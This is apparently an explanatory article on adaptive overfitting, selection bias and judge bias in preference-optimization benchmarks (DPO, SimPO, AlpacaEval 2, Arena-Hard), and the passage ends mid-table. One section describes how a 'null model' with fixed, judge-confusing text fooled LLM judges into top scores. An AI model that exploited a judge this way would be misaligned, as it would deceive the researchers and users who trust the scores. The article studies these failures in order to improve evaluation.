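# Adaptive overfitting to held-out sets in preference optimization research

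## Preference optimization and the benchmarks that score it

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better, so that the model learns to favour answers of that kind. It comes late in the training of a chat assistant, after the model can already write fluent text and answer questions. Since 2023 researchers have published many methods for it, and most papers compare methods on the same few small benchmarks, with another language model as the judge.

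If researchers try many methods and settings and keep whichever scores best on a benchmark, part of the winning score is luck with those particular prompts and will not carry over to new ones. This inflation is called adaptive overfitting. How large it can get depends on how many settings the methods have and on how the benchmarks turn answers into scores.

### From text predictor to DPO

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large Llama model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then goes on to gambling legislation and calendar facts about 2009. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly fixes this. Developers train the model further on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to predict those answers one token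 (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference optimization starts from the resulting SFT model.

SFT gives the model only examples to copy, while preference data also includes examples to avoid. Each item is a triplet of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". In early work, human annotators chose between the answers. Now a strong language model often does, as in UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset labeled this way.

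The older way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model, and its method, DPO, became the standard one.

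The derivation is short. RLHF maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. This problem has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

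$$r = \beta\,\big[h(y) + \log Z\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the trained model gives to answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and $Z$ is the rescaling factor. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive when training has made the answer likelier. Now assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $Z$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference. Only the two language models remain, and training can fit the observed preferences directly by minimizing, on average over all pairs,

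$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, creating a gap of 5. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.47, so widening the gap can still reduce it substantially. With β = 0.5, the same gap brings the loss down to 0.08, leaving little to gain from widening it further. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

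The learning rate sets the size of each update. It does not appear in the formula, but it determines how much the model changes during training, which for these methods is often a single pass over the data. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth by default, but raised β to 0.5 for summarization. According to Lambert, DPO caught on only after people found the right data and settings for it, particularly "surprisingly low learning rates". Settings chosen before training, such as β and the learning rate, are called hyperparameters, and a complete set of their values is a configuration.

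DPO soon had so many descendants that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, needed a taxonomy with four branches to sort them. Four of these DPO variants matter most here, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set their loss functions side by side:

- IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, which pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it without end.
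- KTO learns from answers that need not come in pairs, comparing each one's log-ratio with a common reference point.
- ORPO drops the reference model and adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term that contrasts the odds of the two answers.
- SimPO also drops the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, so that length matters less, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ.

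Lambert thinks the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If so, the true differences between methods are small, and chance produces small differences more easily than large ones.

### Held-out data and the LLM judge

Machine learning researchers conventionally divide their data into three sets to limit the effect of luck on reported results. The model learns from the training set. Researchers compare configurations on a development set, which the model never trains on, and keep the test set for the final report. The test score is a fair estimate of performance on new cases as long as nobody has used that set to choose anything. For example, *LSC-DPO* (2026) fixed its training settings first, then scored the same trained models on the benchmark MT-Bench with no further tuning.

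Chat models pose a further difficulty because open-ended questions have no answer key. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that compares two answers or grades one. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed GPT-4 a query and two responses in random order, asked which was more helpful, and had it write a one-sentence comparison before choosing. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer.

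AlpacaEval 2 is the best-known benchmark of this type. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluated model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge, comparing each pair of answers and outputting a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities times 100, so a model identical to the reference scores 50. The original AlpacaEval began as a development metric for one model, Alpaca, and later became a public leaderboard, and since then it has been unclear whether it is a development set or a test set.

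LLM judges also like long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the figure was 64.3%. Nothing about the model had changed except the instruction. Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts,

$$\text{logistic}\big(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term}\big),$$

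in which the length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers (squashed, so that extreme differences count for less) and the instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others. Then they set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all 805 instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would have been had both answers been equally long. Under this correction the range from concise to detailed shrinks to 41.9–51.6%. The ranking of models also moves closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models: the rank correlation rises from 0.94 to 0.98. That is good evidence that the benchmark can order very different chatbots. It says less about whether a two-point gap between two versions of the same small model is real.

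Two other benchmarks usually accompany AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard v0.1 has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. Its score is a raw win rate with no length correction, and Meng and colleagues suspect it favours long answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up turn. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference answers from | Judge | Score |
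|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (version 0314) | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | none | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average grade, 1–10 |

### SimPO as a typical study

The SimPO paper is a good example of how researchers combine these pieces. Meng and colleagues trained two model families, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a Base and an Instruct setup. In the Base setups, they trained the SFT model themselves on UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations, and then ran preference optimization on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setups, they started from the chat models that Meta and Mistral had released and made new preference pairs. The chat model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the best and worst became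 the chosen and rejected answers.

Within each setup every method trained on the same data from the same starting point. There were nine methods, SimPO included, and so 36 trained models, each with a score on all three benchmarks. The headline was SimPO's lead over DPO, which reached 7.5 points on Arena-Hard and 6.4 on AlpacaEval 2. The two figures come from different setups:

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO → SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO → SimPO |
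|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 → 21.5 (+6.4) | 10.4 → 16.6 (+6.2) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 (+5.3) | 16.3 → 21.0 (+4.7) |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 → 22.0 (+3.8) | 15.9 → 23.4 (+7.5) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 (+4.4) | 32.6 → 33.8 (+1.2) |

SimPO wins every one of these comparisons. MT-Bench hardly separates the methods, and with GPT-4 as judge, SimPO and DPO are level in all four setups. The older variants IPO, KTO and ORPO all score below plain DPO on the length-controlled win rate in all four setups, even though Meng and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best result.

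The larger gains are well outside ordinary sampling error. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base, the 95% interval for DPO runs from 14.1 to 18.1 and the one for SimPO from 21.6 to 25.4. With Llama-3-Instruct, the intervals overlap heavily. But these intervals are calculated as if each model had been picked before anyone saw any scores. They account for luck in which prompts the benchmark contains, but not for choosing a configuration because it did well on those prompts.

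Hyperparameters and training data also give researchers many results to choose from. Meng and colleagues later trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, on pairs ranked by a stronger reward model. The length-controlled win rate was 38.8 at the lowest rate, 44.6 at the middle one and 53.7 at the highest. This 15-point spread from a single hyperparameter is more than twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Over the same range, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.9% to 57.4%. Better data also raised scores more than the change of method did, as DPO went from 40.3 to 48.2 on the newly ranked pairs, a larger gain than the original one from DPO to SimPO.

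### The same setup in 2026

Meng and colleagues encouraged other researchers to adopt their settings, and two years later many still use them. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) train Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and follow SimPO's tuning protocol for two of their baselines. They report results on all three benchmarks, using the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge on two of them. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses preference data that the SimPO team released and includes SimPO as a main baseline. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) centres its experiments on the Instruct setup alone, on the grounds that a comparison with SimPO is indirectly a comparison with every method in the SimPO paper. It keeps the GPT-4 judge for one set of AlpacaEval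 2 scores so that they are comparable with earlier results.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) evaluates on only the first 200 AlpacaEval prompts to save on judging costs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes models already trained with SimPO and trains them a little further. Its Llama-3 model goes from 48.71 to 49.53 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.3 to 37.3 on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a one-point gain is equivalent to changing the verdicts on five of them from a loss to a win.

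Margins of that size are now common. The new method in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) scores 0.66 points above SimPO's 25.91 on the length-controlled win rate. Meng and colleagues had reported 53.7 for SimPO with the same starting model and preference pairs ranked by the same reward model. Different training settings, a different judge or different sampling could each explain a gap that large, and any of them would have a much larger effect than the 0.66-point lead. *AdaDPO* (2026) is more careful than most papers. It states that it reports the best of 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method, and it does not treat a 0.02-point lead on MT-Bench as meaningful.

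SimPO's gains were several times larger than these recent ones and may well be mostly real. But they were measured on the same 805, 500 and 80 prompts that researchers repeatedly use to decide which methods to build on. Scoring the same SimPO and DPO models on a fresh set of prompts of the same kind would show how much of the 6.4-point gain remains.

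## What adaptive overfitting is and how it differs from other causes of inflated scores

Suppose someone scored SimPO and DPO on fresh prompts, and SimPO's 6.4-point lead shrank to 4. Adaptive overfitting could explain the missing 2.4 points. So could training data that contained some of the old prompts, or new prompts of a slightly different kind. Some of the remaining 4 points might come from answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates higher than people do. Telling these causes apart requires an exact definition of adaptive overfitting.

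### The definition

Let $S$ be a test set of $n$ prompts, drawn at random from a large population of prompts. Write $s_S(m)$ for the average score of model $m$ on $S$ under some fixed judge, and $s_P(m)$ for its population score, the average it would get from the same judge over the whole population. Researchers look at scores on $S$ and end up with a selected model $\hat m$. Adaptive overfitting is

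$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_S(\hat m) - s_P(\hat m)\big],$$

where the expectation averages over all the test sets that chance could have produced, and over the randomness in training and judging. One condition applies: $S$ may influence the choice of model only through the scores.

This quantity is zero for a model that researchers fixed before looking at $S$. Its score may be 2 points too high or too low on one test set, but the errors average out over many possible test sets. When researchers use scores to choose a model, they are more likely to pick one whose score is too high by chance, so the errors of the chosen models no longer average out. In the simplest case, a researcher scores several candidates once and reports the best, and the overstatement is entirely selection bias. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse and define it for leaderboards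 as the expected score of the top-ranked model minus its true mean.

Further rounds can add to the bias because researchers use earlier scores to design new candidates. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this adaptive dependence from selection within a round, because the standard corrections for testing many candidates assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

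Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) use another definition in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They train a pool of models, pick one winner by development-set score and another by test-set score, and measure the gap between the two winners' test scores. This gap cannot be negative, because the test-tuned winner has the highest test score in the pool. If the development and test sets are equally large and of the same kind, both winners are equally good on average, and the expected gap equals the quantity defined above.

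Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, instead ask what score to expect on fresh data if someone reran the whole tuning procedure and used the resulting model. That number is arguably more useful to a reader who wants to adopt SimPO and will have to tune it again.

### The parts of a reported gain

The headline of a preference optimization paper is usually a difference between two scores. Averaged over possible test sets, it is a sum:

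reported gain = true gain + selection bias + seed noise + contamination + judge exploitation + distribution shift.

Each term is a difference between the new method and the baseline. The true gain is how much more often people would prefer the new method's answers on the prompts they care about, averaged over training runs. The other terms come from different sources, and different repeat experiments remove them.

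| Part | Source | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Test scores guided the choice of model | Fresh prompts of the same kind |
| Seed noise | A lucky or unlucky training run | Retraining with new random seeds |
| Contamination | Test prompts in the training data | Fresh prompts, or clean training data |
| Judge exploitation | Answers that the judge overrates | A different judge, or human raters |
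| Distribution shift | Benchmark prompts differ in kind from those that matter | Prompts of the kind that matter |

Seed noise is easy to mistake for adaptive overfitting. The random seed fixes details such as the order of the training data, so two runs of the same configuration with different seeds produce somewhat different models. A model from a lucky run really is better, and it will stay better on new prompts. But a researcher who trains one configuration five times and keeps only the best run will overstate how well the method works.

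Fresh prompts remove selection bias and contamination alike, so a drop in score doesn't reveal which of them was there. Worse, nobody can re-collect a test set that matches the original in every respect. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, wrote the problem down exactly. With $S'$ for the new test set and $P'$ for the population it really samples,

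$$s_S - s_{S'} = (s_S - s_P) + (s_P - s_{P'}) + (s_{P'} - s_{S'}).$$

The drop in a model's score on a new test set has three parts: an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and ordinary sampling error. Sampling error shrinks as the new set grows, but one model's drop isn't enough to separate the other two. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many models from a decade of research. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if adaptivity were the main cause, their scores should drop more than those of earlier models.

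### Cases that test the definition

A model whose training data included the 805 AlpacaEval prompts together with good answers has a benchmark score higher than its population score. Recht and colleagues count training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity, but under the definition used here it is contamination, because the test set reached the model through training text and not through scores. Limiting the number of evaluations does not help with contamination, because the model's score is inflated the first time anyone evaluates it. Contamination and adaptive overfitting can also combine. If one of ten training sets is contaminated, a researcher who tries them all and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has a good chance of picking it.

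Training on prompts that resemble the test prompts is a separate cause of inflated scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, reports that adding Arena conversations to a model's fine-tuning data raised its Arena-Hard score by an estimated 112% in relative terms, with little benefit on other tasks. If none of those conversations contained a test prompt, the model's population score rose too, because the model had improved on Arena-style prompts in general. The higher score would then mislead only users with other kinds of prompts.

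Judge exploitation has an extreme case of its own. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. Simple pleas for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But a text whose format confused the judge about what it was comparing scored higher than the best verified entries on the public leaderboards at the time:

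| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues treated the benchmark prompts as private and refined the null model's text on a few prompts from UltraFeedback. The text also worked on the benchmark prompts, so a fresh set of 805 would give about the same win rate. Adaptive overfitting is therefore close to zero here, even though the score is worthless. The population score in the definition depends on the judge's ratings, so even a reusable test set with perfect statistical guarantees would confirm the null model's 86.5% win rate, although a human reader would object to it.

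Reward over-optimization is closer to adaptive overfitting, since both come from selecting strongly on an imperfect measurement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and then optimized answers against the proxy. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries on evaluation prompts. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. At the β values that constrained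 this movement least, performance peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data.

The imperfect measurement in these experiments is the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved, in a simplified model, that the true reward gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. Beyond a certain $K$, only more data can raise this ceiling. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

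Over-optimization happens during training and does not depend on a test set. Researchers notice it when the held-out win rate falls, whereas adaptive overfitting makes a held-out score too high. The two problems overlap when a researcher uses a curve of test-set win rates to choose β or decide when to stop training. The peak of that curve is the highest of several noisy scores, so selection biases it upward.

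Adaptive overfitting can happen even if nobody tunes on the test set. For example, 50 groups might each propose one method, train it once with settings fixed in advance, and evaluate it once on AlpacaEval 2. If everyone then builds on the method with the highest score, that score has the same selection bias as if one person had run all 50 methods and picked the best, even though each paper looks sound on its own.

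*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured a small, fast version of this process. Language models produced four rewrites of their own task instructions per round, and a rewrite replaced the current instruction whenever it scored best on a fixed set of items. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13.6 points when the set had 16 items, by 7.2 with 64 items and by 1.7 with 256. Research fields move more slowly and use larger benchmarks, but the number of candidates is much harder to count.

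Keeping a test set secret prevents contamination but doesn't help much against selection bias, which requires only access to scores. On Chatbot Arena, voters write the prompts, so there is no fixed list to leak. Yet *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let providers publish only the best result. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Both intervals were roughly ±20, so a difference of that size is expected by chance. Deliberate attacks can extract far more from the returned scores than picking the best result does.

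### How large selection bias gets

If we treat each verdict on a prompt as a win or a loss, the standard error at a 50% win rate over $n$ prompts is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.76 percentage points for 805 prompts. *AdaDPO* reports a standard error of 1.8 for its best models, so the approximation is good.

If we score $k$ equally good configurations, their scores scatter around the common true value, and the highest exceeds it by $\kappa_k$ standard errors on average, where $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The best score among 16 independent configurations is therefore too high by an average of 1.77 × 1.76, or about 3.1 points. Going from 16 configurations to 100 adds only another 1.3 points.

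Independence is too pessimistic, though. Configurations of one method answer the same prompts, often in similar ways, so their errors move together. Split each error into a part that all configurations share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally and can't affect which one wins. Only the part specific to each configuration creates bias, and if $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors and $\sigma$ the standard error,

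$$\text{selection bias} = \kappa_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

If the correlation were 0.8, for example, the 3.1 points would fall to 1.4. Anyone with the prompt-by-prompt verdicts can calculate the actual correlation.

| Prompts | Standard error at a 50% win rate | Best of 16, independent | Best of 16, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.76 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 2.24 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
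| 80 (the size of MT-Bench) | 5.59 | 9.9 | 4.4 |

MT-Bench reports grades rather than win rates, so the last row shows how much a win rate would be inflated if it were measured on 80 prompts. If grades on MT-Bench's 1–10 scale had a standard deviation of 2 across questions, the best of 16 would be 0.4 too high with independent errors and 0.2 too high with correlated ones.

All these figures assume that the configurations are equally good, which is the worst case. If one configuration is so much better that it wins on practically any test set, the errors in its score average out, as they would if the researcher had chosen it in advance. Xu and colleagues calculated the bias for two models on 500 tasks. When the true scores are half a point apart, the worse model wins 43% of the time and the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average. When they are 10 points apart, the bias is 0.008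 points.

For more than two candidates, Hu and Tang give a formula that covers the range in between. If true quality varies among the configurations with standard deviation $s$, and $e = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is the error specific to each configuration, the bias is

$$\kappa_k\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.8, $e$ is 0.79 points. If the true win rates of the 16 configurations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the bias drops from 1.4 to 0.5 points. The win rates of the three SimPO learning rates in the previous section were up to 15 points apart, so luck almost certainly didn't determine which one scored best. Luck matters much more once a researcher has found the right region and is choosing among settings whose win rates are within a point of one another.

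Xu and colleagues also estimated the bias on real leaderboards. They repeatedly resampled the tasks, re-ranked the models, and measured how far the winner's score on each resample exceeded its score on the full set of tasks. Their correction lowers the top score on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, which has 208 models, from 77.83 to 77.29. On an instruction-following benchmark with 50 tasks, the correction is 3.86 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The AlpacaEval correction is small, but it covers only the choice among the 208 listed models and doesn't account for any search each team ran before submitting.

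### When the bias distorts a comparison

Most papers claim that one method beats another, and bias distorts that claim only to the extent that it differs between the two methods. *AdaDPO* tested both methods in the same 16 configurations, and the best length-controlled win rates were 48.3 for the new method and 46.4 for DPO. Both numbers are probably too high. There is no particular reason to think the 1.9-point gap is inflated, but with standard errors near 1.8, it could be due to chance. The paper also compares the methods within each configuration, and AdaDPO wins 13 of the 16 comparisons. This result doesn't depend on selecting the best scores, but the comparisons all use the same prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent trials.

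Fregonara and colleagues observed this cancellation when they tuned eight image classifiers on the test set of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Every classifier's score rose by 0.08 to 0.18 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

The main problem is trying more configurations of one method than of another. If researchers try 16 configurations of a new method and only one of the baseline, the new method will lead by 3.1 points on average if errors are independent, or by 1.4 if their correlation is 0.8, even when the two methods are identical. Trying four configurations of the baseline reduces the false lead to 1.3 or 0.6 points, respectively.

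Unequal tuning may distort the comparison more than luck does. In the earlier example, where true win rates vary by 2 points among configurations, the best of 16 scores 3.8 points above the average configuration, and 3.3 of those points are real improvement from tuning. A baseline left at an average setting doesn't get that improvement. Testing on fresh prompts would confirm the 3.3 points, and readers would credit them to the new loss function even though they came from the search. Only tuning the baseline just as hard would expose the mistake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates a similar effect, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer tests several variants and the stronger family's developer submits only one.

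Equal budgets don't guarantee that the bias cancels. Suppose one method's 16 configurations are practically tied, while the other's vary by 2 points. At a correlation of 0.8, the biases are 1.4 and 0.5 points, so the comparison favors the less sensitive method by almost a point.

The error can also make a new method look worse than it is. Hu and Tang distinguish the inflation of a score from the overstatement of a gain, which is the new candidate's inflation minus that of whatever it replaces. In their 16-item experiments, gains over an instruction that had already won earlier rounds were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicts for a fresh set of items. A published SimPO score selected through an extensive search is similarly inflated, so a barely tuned new method could lose to it despite being slightly better.

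## Undisclosed choices and tuning in preference optimization papers

To correct a winning score for selection bias, a reader has to know how many candidates the researchers compared and which data they used to compare them. Most papers list the learning rates and β values tested, but they tend to omit many smaller decisions, such as those about decoding, checkpoints and judges, which researchers may not think of as a search. About a decade before DPO, statisticians and psychologists worked out how such decisions affect published findings.

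### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that a researcher who runs a single analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem.

1. A dataset allows many reasonable analyses. A researcher can include everyone or only some participants, and can use one outcome measure or average several.
2. The hypothesis rarely picks out one of them. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to do differently on a maths test depending on whether its problems concern health care or the military. An effect only in men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological. An effect only in women would fit too, because women might respond more to context.
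3. The researcher looks at the data before settling on an analysis, and picks the one that seems to make most sense.
4. If the data had come out differently, another analysis would have made most sense.
5. A p-value is the probability, if there is no real effect, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. To calculate it, one has to consider all the other data that chance could have produced, and the usual formula assumes that the researcher would have analysed those data in the same way. By step 4 that is false, so false findings are more common than the p-value implies.

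Step 4 is the most open to dispute because it concerns analyses that nobody ran. The p-value depends on what a researcher would have done with other data, so even a sincere claim that they would never have looked at women separately needs some support, such as a plan written in advance.

Suppose a new DPO variant is no better than DPO, and a benchmark's prompts are half writing and half technical. The researcher looks at the results on both halves, notices a larger lead on the technical one, remembers that the new loss was meant to help with reasoning, and runs a single one-sided test there at the 5% level. The chance of a false finding is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the better result.

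Running several analyses and reporting only one that worked is usually called p-hacking. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured the damage it can do by simulating experiments with no real effect and 20 people per group at the start. A researcher in the simulation could report any analysis that reached significance at the 5% level.

| What the researcher may do | False findings |
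|---|---|
| Use either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an interaction with it | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The imaginary researcher who uses all four freedoms finds a nonexistent effect more than half the time. Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a real experiment, which appeared to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people about a year and a half younger.

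They didn't think most psychologists who did such things were cheating. Gelman and Loken describe a researcher who is more innocent still, because there are no failed analyses to hide. So even a complete list of everything the researchers ran can understate the problem, because it leaves out what they would have run if the scores had been different.

### Does this matter without significance tests?

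A machine learning researcher might not worry about undisclosed choices, because few preference optimization papers report p-values that researchers could push below a 5% threshold.

Most preference optimization papers count a method as better if its score is higher, which is a much laxer threshold than statistical significance. If the new method and the baseline are equally good, the new one scores higher about half the time, even when no analysis choices depend on the results. With three independent benchmarks and the freedom to emphasize whichever came out well, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real benchmarks aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but still well above half. Adaptive overfitting also inflates scores whether or not a paper reports p-values.

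A stronger version of the objection is that a researcher who finds a better learning rate gets a better model, whereas a psychologist who drops a condition doesn't make the effect any more real. In the example from the previous section, 3.3 of the 3.8 points gained by tuning were real. I think the objection is right about choices that change the model, such as β or the training data, which bring real improvement mixed with some luck. It doesn't apply to choices that change only the measurement, such as switching to a more favourable judge or benchmark, because they leave the model unchanged. Decoding is in between, since users can adopt the same sampling temperature if they know about it.

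### Where a preference optimization study forks

Many of the examples below come from two studies. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained the same models with DPO under many settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced DICE, a method that trains a model on its own answers over several rounds.

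| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model | SimPO's Arena-Hard lead over DPO was 7.5 points with Llama-3-Base and 1.2 with Llama-3-Instruct (Meng and colleagues) |
| Preference data | For the two largest models, the best of nine settings on one dataset was the worst of the nine on another (Mahadik and colleagues) |
| Learning rate and β | 295 Elo points separated the best and worst settings of one model (Mahadik and colleagues) |
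| Margin γ | SimPO's chosen values ran from 0.3 to 1.6 across four setups, the two ends of the range searched (Meng and colleagues) |
| Checkpoint | One DICE model scored 20.71 after two rounds and 14.02 after three (Chen and colleagues) |
| Seed | One training run per setting, so a good setting and a lucky run look the same (Mahadik and colleagues) |
| Decoding | Sampling temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the setup (Meng and colleagues) |
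| Chat template | A mismatched template is one suspected cause of lower maths scores after training (Meng and colleagues) |
| Judge version | On MT-Bench, SimPO leads DPO in three of four setups with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and in none with GPT-4 (Meng and colleagues) |
| Metric | The new method beats DPO in 13 of 16 settings on length-controlled win rate and in 9 of 16 on raw win rate (*AdaDPO*) |
| Benchmarks | For one model, chat benchmarks favoured a learning rate ten times lower than tests with fixed answers did (Mahadik and colleagues) |

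Even with only two options for each of these eleven choices, there would be 2,048 possible studies. Nobody runs more than a small fraction of them, and many of the choices are harmless. For instance, Meng and colleagues compared five temperatures for Llama-3-Base using the DPO model and then applied the best one to every method, which would favour the baseline if it favoured any method.

### What papers disclose about their tuning

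*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work typically looked for the best method by grid search, training a model at every combination of a few hyperparameter values. Papers differ in how evenly they search and in whether they name the data used to score the trained models.

Chen and colleagues are unusually open about their choices and tuning. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and DICE ranks them by the log-ratio of their probability under the model to their probability under the reference model, with a penalty for length. The best and worst answers form a new preference pair for another round of DPO. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a Llama-3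 model.

For each method and model, Chen and colleagues chose β from two values by the score on AlpacaEval 2 itself. They used the same score to choose γ, the share of original preference data mixed in with the new pairs, which is unrelated to SimPO's margin γ. Tuning γ gave DICE an extra search that the baselines lacked. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem and checked for it by using AlpacaEval 2 as the development set and Arena-Hard as the test set, then swapping the two.

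| γ | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 0.1 | – | – | 27.55 | 39.1 |
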